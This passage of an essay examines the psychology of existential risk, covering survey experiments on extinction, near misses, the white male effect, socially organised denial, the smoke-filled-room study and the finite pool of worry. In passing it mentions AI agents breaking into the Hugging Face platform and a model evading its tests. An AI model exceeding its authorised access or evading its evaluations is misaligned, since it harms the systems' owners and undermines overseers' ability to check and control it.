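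In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a version of Parfit's question to 1,251 British people and 855 Americans. They changed the share of people killed in the middle outcome from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and total death worst then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The table shows the share who agreed with Parfit that the second difference was greater. Each participant saw only one version of the question.

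| Version | British | American |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of people | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| As in the first row, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| As in the first row, but humanity has a very long and much better future if it survives | 77% | 67% |

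Schubert and colleagues concluded that people focus on the victims and overlook the future. The reminder's result is the most interesting, because everyone already knows that humanity would have no future if everyone died, but many people apparently hadn't thought about it until somebody told them to. The reminder may also have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted, but it still persuaded only half of the British participants. Among people who had made reducing existential risk their most important cause, 24 out of 28 agreed with Parfit without any reminder.

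The majority's answer isn't evidence of numbness, because they may simply have been counting deaths. If every death counts equally, the step from nobody dying to 80% dying is four times as large as the step from 80% to 100%. Their answer also doesn't explain much neglect, although Schubert and colleagues suggest it might explain some. Somebody who thinks losing 80% of humanity is nearly as bad as extinction has good reason to want to prevent both.

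The experiments also bear on Yudkowsky's claim that extinction is so large that people "snap into a different mode of thinking". He had heard people who would never hurt a child say that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive, though he admitted this was only an anecdote. When Coleman and colleagues surveyed Americans, about two-thirds said that extinction in the next century would be bad, around 7% said it would be good, and a quarter said neither. So Yudkowsky was right about a sizeable minority. But he also thought that people in this mode stop seeing human deaths as bad, whereas the people in Schubert's experiments seem to have been thinking mainly about the deaths.

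In a separate study, Coleman and colleagues asked 251 Americans to rank eight problems. By average rank, preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. But respondents disagreed a good deal. The standard deviation of extinction's rank was 2.7, compared with about 2.3 if everyone had ranked it at random, so many people must have put it near the top and many others near the bottom.

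People sound more alarmed about extinction when they don't have to rank it against other concerns. In an earlier sample, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". But when Coleman and colleagues asked the same people how likely extinction would have to be for it to be the top priority, the median answer was 30%, far above the 5% likelihood that people estimated.

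Coleman and colleagues then tried to change these priorities. In one experiment, some of the 1,000 participants first said how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This made the larger loss easier to judge. When they answered the same question about extinction, their median was 9.5%, compared with 20% for the other participants. But when they had to divide limited resources between extinction and problems such as healthcare, they gave extinction no more priority than the others did. In another experiment, a short lesson on multiplying an event's likelihood by its consequences also had no effect on priorities. The people who took it thought extinction was less likely than the others did, with a median estimate of 5% compared with 12%.

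Coleman and colleagues' own results give some reason to doubt their suggestion that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. Both experiments measured priorities on a scale from −3 (strongly favouring the other problem) to +3 (strongly favouring preventing extinction). People who received no intervention averaged +0.54 in the first experiment and −0.68 in the second, although both groups were Americans from the same survey website, two months apart. That gap is nearly 0.9 standard deviations, much larger than the effect of either intervention.

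One possible reason is that the first experiment spelled out what extinction means. Everybody in it had just read about a risk that would kill the entire world's population, and the question about priorities mentioned "the entire human population being killed". The second experiment mostly used the word "extinction" instead. This is only a guess, because the order of the questions also differed and nobody assigned people to the two experiments at random. But it fits Yudkowsky's point about descriptions, and researchers could easily test it by giving both wordings to the same sample.

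### Near misses and warning events

Research on floods suggests that a near miss can reassure people as well as give them a precedent to remember. Burton and colleagues (1978), whom Yudkowsky cites, reported that dams and levees made floods less frequent, but people felt safer and took fewer precautions. The floods that still got through did so much damage that the average yearly loss went up. Yudkowsky concluded that people treat the small hazards they have lived through as a limit on how bad things can get.

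The management researchers Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin found in 2012 that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen took more risks afterwards, while people who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. Their scenarios included hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling. The same storm can be seen either way, so the first accounts people hear may matter a great deal.

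Slovic's work on dread suggests that familiarity matters too. His 1987 review discussed the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which killed nobody at the time but led to stricter regulation and enormous costs across the industry. He argued that an accident in a poorly understood system frightens people because they take it as a sign of worse to come, whereas a train crash that kills many may worry few people beyond the victims' families. By this reasoning, early AI incidents, such as the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, should alarm people more than their direct damage would suggest. If such incidents become common and people keep surviving them, people may start to see them more as they see the floods.

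People can take a warning seriously and still draw too narrow a lesson from it. After the September 11 attacks, American regulators banned box-cutters from aeroplanes. Yudkowsky thinks they should have learned to prepare for attacks nobody had anticipated. An AI incident might likewise lead a government to fix one security flaw without making anybody think about extinction.

A near miss can affect only the people who hear about it. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system wrongly reported that American missiles were on their way, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. The Soviet government kept the incident secret for years. Two months later, the television film *The Day After* had Americans thinking about a fictional nuclear war, but almost none of them knew that the false alarm might have brought them close to a real one.

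## Social insulation from danger and from talk of danger

The Soviet government kept Petrov's false alarm secret, but people also give little thought to dangers that nobody hides from them. One possible reason is material insulation, where money, position or place protects them from a harm. Another is social insulation, where the people they live and work with never mention a danger, so they seldom think about it, even if nothing protects them from the danger itself.

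In arguments about AI, some critics say that rich technologists fear extinction because AI's present harms don't affect them. People who fear extinction sometimes reply that others dismiss the risk because showing alarm would embarrass them in front of their friends.

### The "white male effect"

The best-known evidence on material insulation comes from surveys about ordinary hazards. *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (Flynn, Slovic and Mertz, 1994) reported a telephone survey in which 1,512 Americans rated the health risks of 25 hazards, from nuclear power to suntanning. White women gave higher ratings than white men for every hazard, while nonwhite men and women differed significantly only on stress. White men gave lower ratings than everybody else, a pattern researchers now call the white male effect.

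A minority of white men produced most of the gap between white men and everyone else. Flynn and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring white men one by one until the average for the rest matched the average for everyone else, which meant removing 246 of the 616. This procedure would pick out such a group whatever caused the gap, and 101 white women had scores in the same low range. But the 246 men were richer and better educated than the other respondents. About 43% had a college degree, against 26% of the others, and 32% had a household income above $50,000, against 21%. They were also more inclined to trust government and industry to manage technology.

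Flynn and colleagues suggested that white men may worry less because they run and profit from many of the risky activities, though they acknowledged that their survey couldn't fully test this. Money alone doesn't seem to be the reason, because the differences by race and sex barely shrank when the researchers controlled for income, education, political views and how much control people felt they had over risks to their health.

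In *Gender, race, and perceived risk* (2000), Finucane and colleagues used a new national survey and found that white men again differed from other groups, though the pattern was more complex than it had first seemed. Satterfield, Mertz and Slovic used the same survey in *Discrimination, Vulnerability, and Justice in the Face of Risk* (2004) to test the insulation explanation more directly. Their 1,192 respondents answered six questions about vulnerability, such as whether they often felt discriminated against and whether people like them were benefiting from economic growth. People who felt more vulnerable saw more risk in the 19 hazards listed.

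Satterfield and colleagues then checked how much of the white male effect this could explain. After they accounted for vulnerability and beliefs about environmental injustice, the standardised coefficient for race fell from 0.22 to 0.10, while the coefficient for sex fell only from 0.28 to 0.24. In a fuller analysis, income made almost no difference. Feeling exposed to harm therefore explains a good part of the racial gap but little of the gap between men and women, and it isn't the same as being short of money.

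### Kahan's explanation from identity

The legal scholar Dan Kahan thinks these men are protecting their status. He built on a theory by the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky that people believe or dismiss claims about danger depending on whether the claims support the kind of society they prefer. In *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* (2005), Kahan, Braman and colleagues surveyed 1,844 Americans and classified their views of society in two ways. Hierarchists accept differences of rank and role, while egalitarians want to reduce them. Individualists expect people to fend for themselves, while solidarists expect people to look after one another.

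The table shows how concerned each group was about nuclear power, global warming and pollution. Higher numbers mean more concern, and one standard deviation was about 0.6.

| View of society | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hierarchical individualist | 2.61 | 2.90 | 3.21 | 3.31 |
| Hierarchical solidarist | 2.80 | 3.07 | 3.33 | 3.27 |
| Egalitarian individualist | 3.10 | 3.28 | 3.25 | 3.30 |
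| Egalitarian solidarist | 3.23 | 3.35 | 3.38 | 3.34 |

Nearly half of the white men were hierarchical individualists, compared with 8% of the Black men (about a dozen people). Kahan argues that men with this outlook gain status from running businesses and industries, so they have a strong motive to reject the claim that industry is dangerous. *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2007), the published version of the study, is named after this motive.

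When Kahan and colleagues separated out white hierarchical men in their statistical analysis, the remaining differences by sex and race were not significant. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*, a later post about this research, goes further and attributes the whole effect to white men who are both hierarchical and individualist, who make up less than a sixth of the population. The averages in the table are less clear-cut, since white women were significantly more concerned than white men in three of the four rows, including one of the egalitarian ones.

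Kahan's best evidence comes from a question he and his colleagues asked about whether women who have abortions endanger their health. Hierarchists saw more danger than egalitarians did, even among white men, who didn't face the risk themselves. Their own safety can't explain this difference, and if hierarchical men were calm about other dangers because they felt safe, we would expect them to be calm about this one too. But hierarchists tend to disapprove of abortion, and both abortion and pollution were already subjects of party politics in 2004. Identity may have less influence on a danger that political groups haven't yet taken sides on.

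### Does prosperity free attention?

Insulation could also have the opposite effect. People who don't have to worry about the rent might have more time to worry about distant dangers. If so, concern about climate change should be higher in rich countries and fall in recessions.

Survey evidence is mixed on whether people in richer countries worry less about climate change. Bush and Clayton (2022), in *Facing Change*, analysed surveys from 60 countries and found that people in richer countries, especially men, were less concerned. They think people in rich countries expect to lose less from climate change and more from policies to stop it. But Gallup's *Wealthy Nations Don't See Their Own Climate Anxiety* describes a 2025 poll of 140 countries in which 49% of people in high-income countries called climate change a very serious threat to their country, compared with 40% worldwide. The figure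 for rich countries had fallen five points since 2019, while concern worldwide had grown.

Recessions at first seemed to fit the idea better. *Environmental Concern and the Business Cycle* (Kahn and Kotchen, 2010) found that when unemployment rose in an American state, people there searched less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment". *Declining public concern about climate change* (Scruggs and Benegal) found that concern fell more in European countries where unemployment rose more. But comparisons between places can't show whether the people whose finances got worse were the ones who became less concerned.

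To find that out, researchers have to question the same people before and after. Beiser-McGrath (2022), in *COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern*, notes that such studies have typically found no effect. But Meyer (2022), in *Do economic conditions affect climate change beliefs and support for climate action?*, followed Americans after the 2008 financial crisis and found one. Each extra percentage point of local unemployment made people in the labour force three to five points less likely to believe that climate change was real and required action.

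Beiser-McGrath suspected that most recessions had been too mild to change people's priorities, so he compared Britons' answers in November 2019 with the same people's answers in June 2020, a few months into the pandemic. Their average answer fell by about a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 (put the economy first) to 10 (put the environment first). The share who named climate change or the environment as the most important issue fell by about one percentage point. These changes are small for such a severe shock, and the pandemic also gave people many worries besides money.

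People who had a job and kept it moved towards favouring the economy, while those who were unemployed throughout moved towards favouring the environment. Beiser-McGrath thinks fear of losing what one has drives the change more than hardship does. *Economic Conditions and Public Opinion on Climate Change*, a review of this research, similarly concludes that the business cycle affects climate attitudes more than income or employment status does. Joan probably wouldn't start thinking about AI extinction because of a pay rise, but she might stop because of a rumour of redundancies at the bus depot.

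### A warm winter in Norway

Prosperity and security aren't always enough to free people's attention for climate change. In *Living in Denial*, the sociologist Kari Norgaard described a rural Norwegian community, which she called Bygdaby, where she did fieldwork in 2000 and 2001. The first snow came two months late that winter. Nobody could go ice fishing, and the ski industry had to spend heavily on artificial snow. Local and national newspapers explicitly linked the weather to global warming, yet residents didn't write to the papers about it, put pressure on politicians or use less fossil fuel.

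Residents knew about climate change, and many said it worried them. In *Climate Change in the Age of Numbing*, Norgaard quotes a man who held his hands in front of his eyes as he told her, "People want to protect themselves a bit." In her account, thinking about climate change made people afraid for the future and helpless to change it. They also felt guilty because oil had made Norway rich, and the guilt clashed with their view of themselves as decent people who lived close to nature.

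Norgaard's main point is that the residents pushed such feelings away together, through shared habits of conversation and emotion that kept a known danger out of daily life. She calls this socially organised denial. Political meetings dealt with local matters, and a global problem seemed out of place there. Adults were expected to control their emotions and keep small talk light. When climate change did come up, people could remind one another that Norway was a small country and that Americans polluted far more. A resident who wanted to talk about it would have had to break several of these conventions at once.

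Lifton's psychic numbing happens in an individual's mind, so therapy or a good film might relieve it. Socially organised denial is harder for one person to escape, because her neighbours will still change the subject. It also doesn't require anyone to be misinformed. According to a review on the website Skeptical Science, rural Norwegians had been fairly isolated from the campaigns that spread misinformation about climate change in the United States.

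Norgaard studied only one community, so she had no town with different habits to compare it with. Like Joan's inaction on AI, the lack of letters and protests proves little by itself. The interviews are better evidence, because someone who simply found climate change boring would have no reason to protect herself from it.

### The smoke-filled room

Strangers can have a similar effect on one another within minutes. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, male students at Columbia University filled in a questionnaire in a waiting room while smoke began to come through a wall vent. The researchers watched through a one-way mirror for six minutes to see whether anyone would report it.

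Of 24 students who waited alone, 18 (75%) reported the smoke. Ten others each waited with two actors who glanced at the smoke, shrugged and went on writing. Only one of these ten reported it. The other nine coughed, rubbed their eyes and waved the smoke away from their questionnaires. In a third condition, real participants waited in groups of three, and someone reported the smoke in only three of the eight groups (38%). If each participant had been as likely to report it as a student waiting alone, someone would have done so in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³).

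Most of the students who stayed put said afterwards that they hadn't thought the smoke came from a fire. They had taken it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Latané and Darley argue that each student tried to look calm while he checked how the others were reacting, saw calm faces, and concluded that there was nothing to worry about.

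Psychologists call the general pattern pluralistic ignorance. Most people in a group privately hold a view but wrongly think that most of the others don't, because they judge one another by what they say and do in public. In a 1993 study, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that Princeton students were less comfortable with heavy drinking on campus than they believed the average student was.

Many people make the same mistake about climate change. In the Gallup poll, 51% of Americans said climate change was a very serious threat to the country, but only 10% believed that most other Americans thought so. The gap overstates the mistake, because 51% is barely a majority. In high-income countries as a whole, the figures were 49% and 20%, so people who doubted that a majority saw a very serious threat were right.

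Questions that ask for a percentage avoid this problem. Gregg Sparkman, Nathan Geiger and Elke Weber put such questions to about 6,000 Americans for a 2022 paper. Between 66% and 80% of Americans supported the major climate policies in the study, but respondents estimated support at only 37% to 43% on average. People who are unsure of a percentage tend to guess near 50%, which would pull their estimates down toward 50% but not below it. So Americans do seem to mistake a majority view for a minority one.

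### Waiting for a fire alarm

Yudkowsky applied the smoke experiment to AI in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence means AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people. He argued that a fire alarm is useful mainly for social reasons. Smoke under a door is often better evidence of a fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false. But when an alarm rings, everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, and nobody feels foolish for walking out.

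Yudkowsky thought no event would do the same for AGI. Each advance would be open to dispute, and respectable people would keep saying that AGI was decades away until very shortly before somebody built it. He noted that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi thought a nuclear chain reaction in uranium very unlikely, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky concluded that people waiting for a signal to start worrying would never get one.

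These examples show that experts can be badly wrong about a technology they are about to build, but he chose them because the technology arrived. Someone could make an equally good list of machines that experts expected within twenty years and that never came. In *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021), the researcher Katja Grace objected that people deal with many dangers without anything like a fire alarm, usually by gathering evidence and arguing with one another. The students in the waiting room were strangers with six minutes to decide, whereas people have been discussing AI for years, and anyone who is alarmed can say so and give reasons.

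The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction was something like an alarm. Its signatories included the heads of leading AI companies and some of the most cited researchers in the field, which made the worry hard to call disreputable. If embarrassment had been the main thing keeping the public from thinking about AI extinction, interest should then have risen and stayed high, but searches for it remained extremely low. Most Americans are also willing to tell a pollster by phone that they are at least somewhat concerned.

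Joan's colleagues may still never mention AI at work, and she may take their silence for a lack of concern. A survey could check this by asking her what share of them she thinks are worried, then asking them whether they are.

### Who is out of touch about AI?

In *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, an influential 2016 essay in the *New York Times*, the researcher Kate Crawford observed that the loudest warnings about superintelligent machines came from affluent white men. She suggested that for people so materially secure, such a machine might really be the biggest threat. But "for those who already face marginalization or bias, the threats are here," she wrote. Her examples included software that wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders about twice as often as white defendants, and an advertising system that showed women fewer ads for highly paid jobs. Other critics,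 including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, have since made similar points, often adding that talk of extinction distracts people from such harms.

Crawford had grounds for her description of who was talking. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, has provided much of the money and many of the people for work on the risk of human extinction from AI. About 70% of the members who responded to a 2020 survey were men, and about three-quarters were white.

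Her suggestion about why they worry is harder to support. In the general public, people with more money and closer ties to technology are more supportive of advanced AI. For *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans whether they supported developing machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person.

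| Group | Supported developing such machines |
| --- | --- |
| Household income above $100,000 | 47% |
| Household income below $30,000 | 24% |
| Experience of computer science or programming | 45% |
| No such experience | 23% |
| Men | 39% |
| Women | 25% |

Support for developing superintelligence doesn't directly measure worry about extinction, since a person could want it built and still fear it. But if insulation made people preoccupied with superintelligence, we'd expect comfortable groups to be more reluctant to build it. Trippenbach and colleagues found a weak response to existential warnings in every group they tested, which also suggests that insulation doesn't have this effect.

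In Satterfield and colleagues' study, white men rated every hazard except motor vehicles as less risky than white women, nonwhite men and nonwhite women did. The hazards included asteroids, which could in principle kill everyone. People who often felt discriminated against rated the risk from asteroids higher than other people did, though discrimination doesn't affect exposure to that risk. In Flynn and colleagues' survey, the 246 calm white men were also more likely than other people to agree that future generations could take care of themselves when facing risks from today's technologies (64% against 47%). These findings seem to contradict the idea that comfortable people have more time to worry about remote catastrophes. However, nearly everyone rated asteroids as a small risk, and the ratings don't show which dangers people would put first.

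Crawford could fairly answer that she was writing about a few influential people, not the public. But many of the most influential people who dismiss the risk of extinction are also affluent men in technology. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compares the arguments of two computer scientists who appeared on the same podcast. Yann LeCun thinks that people can manage the catastrophic risks of AI through gradual development, and Roman Yampolskiy thinks that nobody can control a superintelligence indefinitely. Both are well protected from biased sentencing software, so this protection can't explain why only one is alarmed.

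The opposite charge, that people dismiss extinction because their social circle finds alarm embarrassing, is most plausible for AI researchers before 2023. In 2015 the prominent researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2016 Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers, who gave a median chance of 5% that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. Researchers who privately held this view might well have kept quiet if they expected their colleagues to laugh. But only about a fifth of those invited took part, and someone who puts the odds at 5% can be sincerely unworried. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Many were by then saying so in public, so there was less hidden alarm to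 attribute to embarrassment.

People who work on AI are far more optimistic about it than the public. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) found that 56% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected this. This gap between the sexes resembles the white male effect, and Kahan would expect people to resist the idea that their own profession is dangerous. But the experts also know more about AI than the public, and the survey can't separate the effect of their knowledge from the effect of their position.

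Social pressure can work in the other direction too. In a group of friends where most expect AI to kill everyone, someone who doubts it may keep quiet. An outsider would then overestimate how many of them are convinced, just as Princeton students overestimated how many of their classmates liked heavy drinking.

### What the origin of a belief can tell us

Even if Crawford were right that some technologists fear extinction only because they have nothing more pressing to fear, AI could still cause it. Whether it will depends on what the machines can do and whether people can control them, not on the technologists' incomes. Rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from is known in philosophy as the genetic fallacy. Likewise, people who dismiss extinction to avoid embarrassment may still be right, if only by luck.

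Koçak and colleagues give some reason to think that evidence could help settle the dispute. They used language models to break down arguments about AI from a large set of podcast interviews. On extinction, the optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. LeCun and Yampolskiy agree that extinction would be unacceptable and share a view of the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Researchers can investigate these questions whoever raises them. However, the study covered only the reasons that guests expressed, which may not be their real ones.

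How someone came to a belief does matter when we treat their belief as evidence. Most people can't assess the technical arguments about AI, so they go by how worried other people seem. The smoke experiment shows how misleading this can be. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that the smoke comes from a dangerous fire might look into the room and see a student calmly filling in a form. We can assume that students always stay calm when smoke is harmless, and that in a real fire they behave as they did in the experiment. A student on his own would stay put in only 25% of fires, so his calm should lower her estimate to 20%. A student sitting with two calm companions would stay put in 90% of fires, so his calm should lower it only to 47%.

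If a hundred people are calm because they take their cue from one another, or alarmed because they learned to worry from the same few friends, their agreement may therefore be little better evidence than one person's opinion. Agreement counts for more when people reached their views separately, or when they hold a view that is awkward for them. A researcher who says her own company's product could kill everyone gives up some of the status that Kahan thinks people protect, though she may also gain some if the warning makes the product sound powerful.

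Social position also affects what people can find out. A defendant whom a program has wrongly marked as dangerous knows things about it that its designers may never have noticed, and an engineer who has watched a model evade its tests knows things that the defendant doesn't. If a government asks only one of them which dangers to prepare for, it will probably get an incomplete list, even if everything on it is true.

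## Whether worry and attention are limited

A rumour of redundancies at the bus depot might stop Joan thinking about AI extinction. She might also become less worried about it, or she might be just as troubled whenever somebody brings it up but have no time to think about it this month. Psychologists have a hypothesis for each outcome, and the COVID-19 pandemic gave them an unusually good chance to compare the two.

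### The finite pool of worry

The idea that worry is limited grew out of narrower research on how people prefer to time emotional events. In 1991 the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer asked people whether they would rather have two such events close together or further apart. People generally preferred to spread bad events out. Linville and Fischer suggested that people have a limited store of emotional resources for coping with bad news, which refills with time.

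In 1997 the psychologist Elke Weber proposed that worry is limited in a similar way, which would explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, wrote that when people worry more about one risk, their concern about others goes down, "as if people had only so much capacity for worry". This idea is called the finite pool of worry. Weber warned that campaigners who frighten people about global warming might make them less concerned about other dangers, so she advised scientists and officials to decide which set of risks they want the public to keep in mind.

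Weber cites Linville and Fischer for the claim that one worry lowers another, but their finding that people prefer to get bad news on separate days is weak evidence for it. She has better evidence from an experiment that Hansen, Marx and Weber (2004) ran with Argentine farmers. The farmers made the same planting decisions in two scenarios and rated their worry about politics, weather, the cost of supplies and crop prices from 0 to 10. When the second scenario added a forecast of bad weather for the coming season, farmers worried more about the weather and less about politics, though nothing political had changed. Within each scenario, farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the weather, with correlations of −0.50 and −0.47.

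These correlations are about what a strictly limited pool could produce. If *n* worries have to add up to a fixed total, and all of them vary equally, the average correlation between pairs is

ρ = −1 / (n − 1)

For four worries, the average correlation between pairs is −0.33, and some pairs will be more negative. But the farmers rated all four worries together, so some may have used the scale as a ranking and lowered their rating for politics to show that the weather now mattered more. In that case, their priorities changed, but they may have been as worried about politics as before.

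Weber also thought that Americans' fear of terrorism after the September 11 attacks seemed to have reduced their concern about the environment and civil liberties. She offered this only as an illustration.

If worry is limited, how much a new worry displaces others depends on how close a person already is to the limit. If Joan is at her limit, any worry about redundancies has to replace worry about something else. If she normally worries far less than she could, she can worry about redundancies as well as everything else. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a defender can explain any failure to find displacement by saying that people had not reached their limit. A complete test would require measuring all of a person's worries over time. Nobody can realistically do that, so researchers usually test whether worry about one threat falls when worry about another rises.

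### Two rivals

The finite pool of attention is the hypothesis that when people pay more attention to one threat, they pay less to others, whether or not they also worry less about them. On this view, Joan may stop thinking about AI because of the redundancies but still find the prospect of extinction horrible.

Affect generalisation is the idea that fear of one thing makes people more fearful of others, which is the opposite of what the finite pool of worry predicts. Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky (1983) gave people a short newspaper report of a tragic death, then asked them to estimate how common various dangers were. Those who read the report gave higher estimates for many dangers. To the researchers' surprise, the increase was no larger for dangers that resembled the one in the report. A happy story lowered the estimates in the same general way.

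The table shows what each hypothesis predicts for climate change when a pandemic begins to frighten people and take up their time.

| Hypothesis | Worry about climate change | Attention to climate change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finite pool of worry | Falls | Probably falls too |
| Finite pool of attention | Could go either way | Falls |
| Affect generalisation | Rises | Could go either way |

The last two are compatible. People could think about climate change less often during a pandemic and feel worse about it when they do.

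### What surveys found during the pandemic

COVID-19 gave most of the world a large new worry within a few weeks, for reasons unrelated to public opinion on the climate. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) used the pandemic to test whether worry and attention are limited in the United States, Italy and China. They found that as people worried more about COVID-19 and gave it more attention, they gave climate change less attention but worried about it no less. The paper, which Weber co-wrote, concludes that there is "limited evidence" for the hypothesis she named.

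The supplement to an earlier version of the paper, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, gives the sizes of these effects. The researchers had 15,271 survey responses from six cities, but only about a quarter of respondents were asked how much they had been thinking about some of the subjects. The table shows how many points the answers moved on the survey's scales each time the logarithm of daily COVID-19 cases rose by one, which is a 2.7-fold rise in cases if the logarithm is natural.

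| Subject | Worry | Thought |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The economy | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| Jobs | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| Climate change | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| Terrorism | 0.00 | −0.02 |

As cases rose, people thought less about climate change and terrorism. The declines were statistically significant but very small. Even a thousandfold rise in cases would be associated with a decline of only about 0.07 points in thought about climate change, compared with a gap of 0.43 points between Dallas and Beijing on the same question. So people's own reports only weakly support the idea that attention is a finite pool. People also thought more about the economy and jobs as cases rose, presumably because the pandemic threatened both.

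In an April 2020 survey of 5,059 Americans, people who were one point more worried about COVID-19 were about half a point more worried about climate change, after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology, age and other differences. A generally anxious temperament can't be the whole explanation, because the same extra point went with just 0.07 points more worry about immigration. Sisco and colleagues found that the belief that COVID-19 and climate change were related problems accounted for part of the relationship.

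Comparing the same people at different times avoids some of these difficulties. On a poster about the project, Sisco and colleagues reported that when people's worry about COVID-19 increased, their worry about climate change tended to be higher too, which they summed up as "worry begets worry". This overstates the result in the six cities, where worry about climate change rose by about a hundredth of a point for each 2.7-fold rise in cases. There is better evidence that one fear doesn't displace another than that it spreads.

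Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, questioned 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after about three months of lockdown. Of four average ratings of how serious climate change was, only the one for respondents and their families changed significantly, falling by 0.10 points on a five-point scale. Respondents also became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real and that humans were causing it.

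Evensen and colleagues asked respondents whether COVID-19 or climate change was the bigger threat to the future. For the UK, 43% chose COVID-19 and 42% chose climate change. For the world as a whole, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19. Asking about the future favours climate change, but respondents answered during the worst pandemic in a century.

Believing that something is serious isn't the same as worrying about it, and Evensen and colleagues recommend that later studies ask more directly about feelings. Climate protests, Australian wildfires and a new British emissions law were also in the news between the two surveys, and might have raised concern by about as much as the pandemic lowered it. But the researchers found that people who had heard about the protests, fires and similar events hadn't changed their ratings more than others.

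In *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a 'finite pool of worry'*, Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022) used a Norwegian panel of 7,998 people who answered the question "How worried are you about climate change?" in January 2020, before the virus reached Norway, and again in January 2021. Average worry fell slightly, from 3.48 to 3.39 on a scale from 1 to 5, among everyone who answered in either year, including people who later dropped out.

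If people's pool of worry had been full, the fall should have been much larger. For example, if the pandemic had taken up a fifth of everyone's worry and shrunk their other worries in proportion, the Norwegian average would have dropped by roughly 0.5 points, since it stood 2.48 points above the bottom of the scale. It actually dropped by 0.09.

Gregersen and colleagues found no relationship between the change in people's climate worry and how much they worried that they or their relatives would catch the virus, among the 2,065 people who had reported both. If fear of the virus had displaced fear of climate change, the people who feared the virus most should have lost the most worry about the climate. People born in 1980 or later showed no significant fall in climate worry, though most older people were no more worried about infection than this younger group.

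Something other than fear of infection must therefore have lowered Norwegians' worry about the climate. The survey asked only about catching the virus, so another worry, such as money or loneliness, could have been the cause. Norway had few cases and its residents weren't very worried about infection, so this was an easier test for the idea of a limited pool of worry than Italy in March 2020 would have been.

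### What people posted

Evensen and colleagues also examined almost 124 million tweets with a location in or around the UK. The word "climate" appeared in 0.145% of them from March 2019 to February 2020, but in 0.064% from March to August 2020. This is a fall of about 56%, although people's ratings of the seriousness of climate change in the UK had hardly moved.

The fall is too large to have happened just because tweets about COVID-19 displaced tweets on every other subject in equal proportion. Tweets containing "covid" made up 1.5% of the total in the later period, which would have lowered "climate" only from 0.145% to 0.143%. Many tweets about the pandemic used other words, such as "lockdown", but even if pandemic tweets had made up a tenth of the total, "climate" would have fallen only to about 0.13%. People who used to tweet about climate change may have been especially likely to switch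 to the pandemic, since both subjects interest people who follow the news. Lockdown also stopped most marches, which had prompted tweets the year before.

The fall was steeper on Facebook. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, looked at all the links that Americans shared there between August 2019 and December 2020. Until late March 2020, a median of 0.25% of each day's shared links mentioned climate change or global warming. Over the next four and a half months, the median was 0.05%, or 80% lower. The number of climate links also fell, so people hadn't merely added pandemic links to their usual ones.

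Sharing of climate links then rebounded in the autumn, during record wildfires in the western United States, and the rebound was largest in the West. The pandemic was far from over, but people evidently had some attention to spare for climate change once the wildfires were burning.

All of this is compatible with a finite pool of attention. But the political scientists Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh thought that tweets also supported the finite pool of worry. According to *When society worries about COVID, concerns about climate change subside* (2022), a university press release about their study, they analysed nearly 19 million tweets and found that people tweeted less about climate change as COVID-19 cases and deaths rose. They accounted for media coverage and natural disasters, among other things. The yearly total fell from about 8 million in 2019 to 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million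 in 2021, although Twitter had more users by then. They also found less fear and anger in climate tweets when cases and deaths were high, and took this as a sign that people were less worried about climate change.

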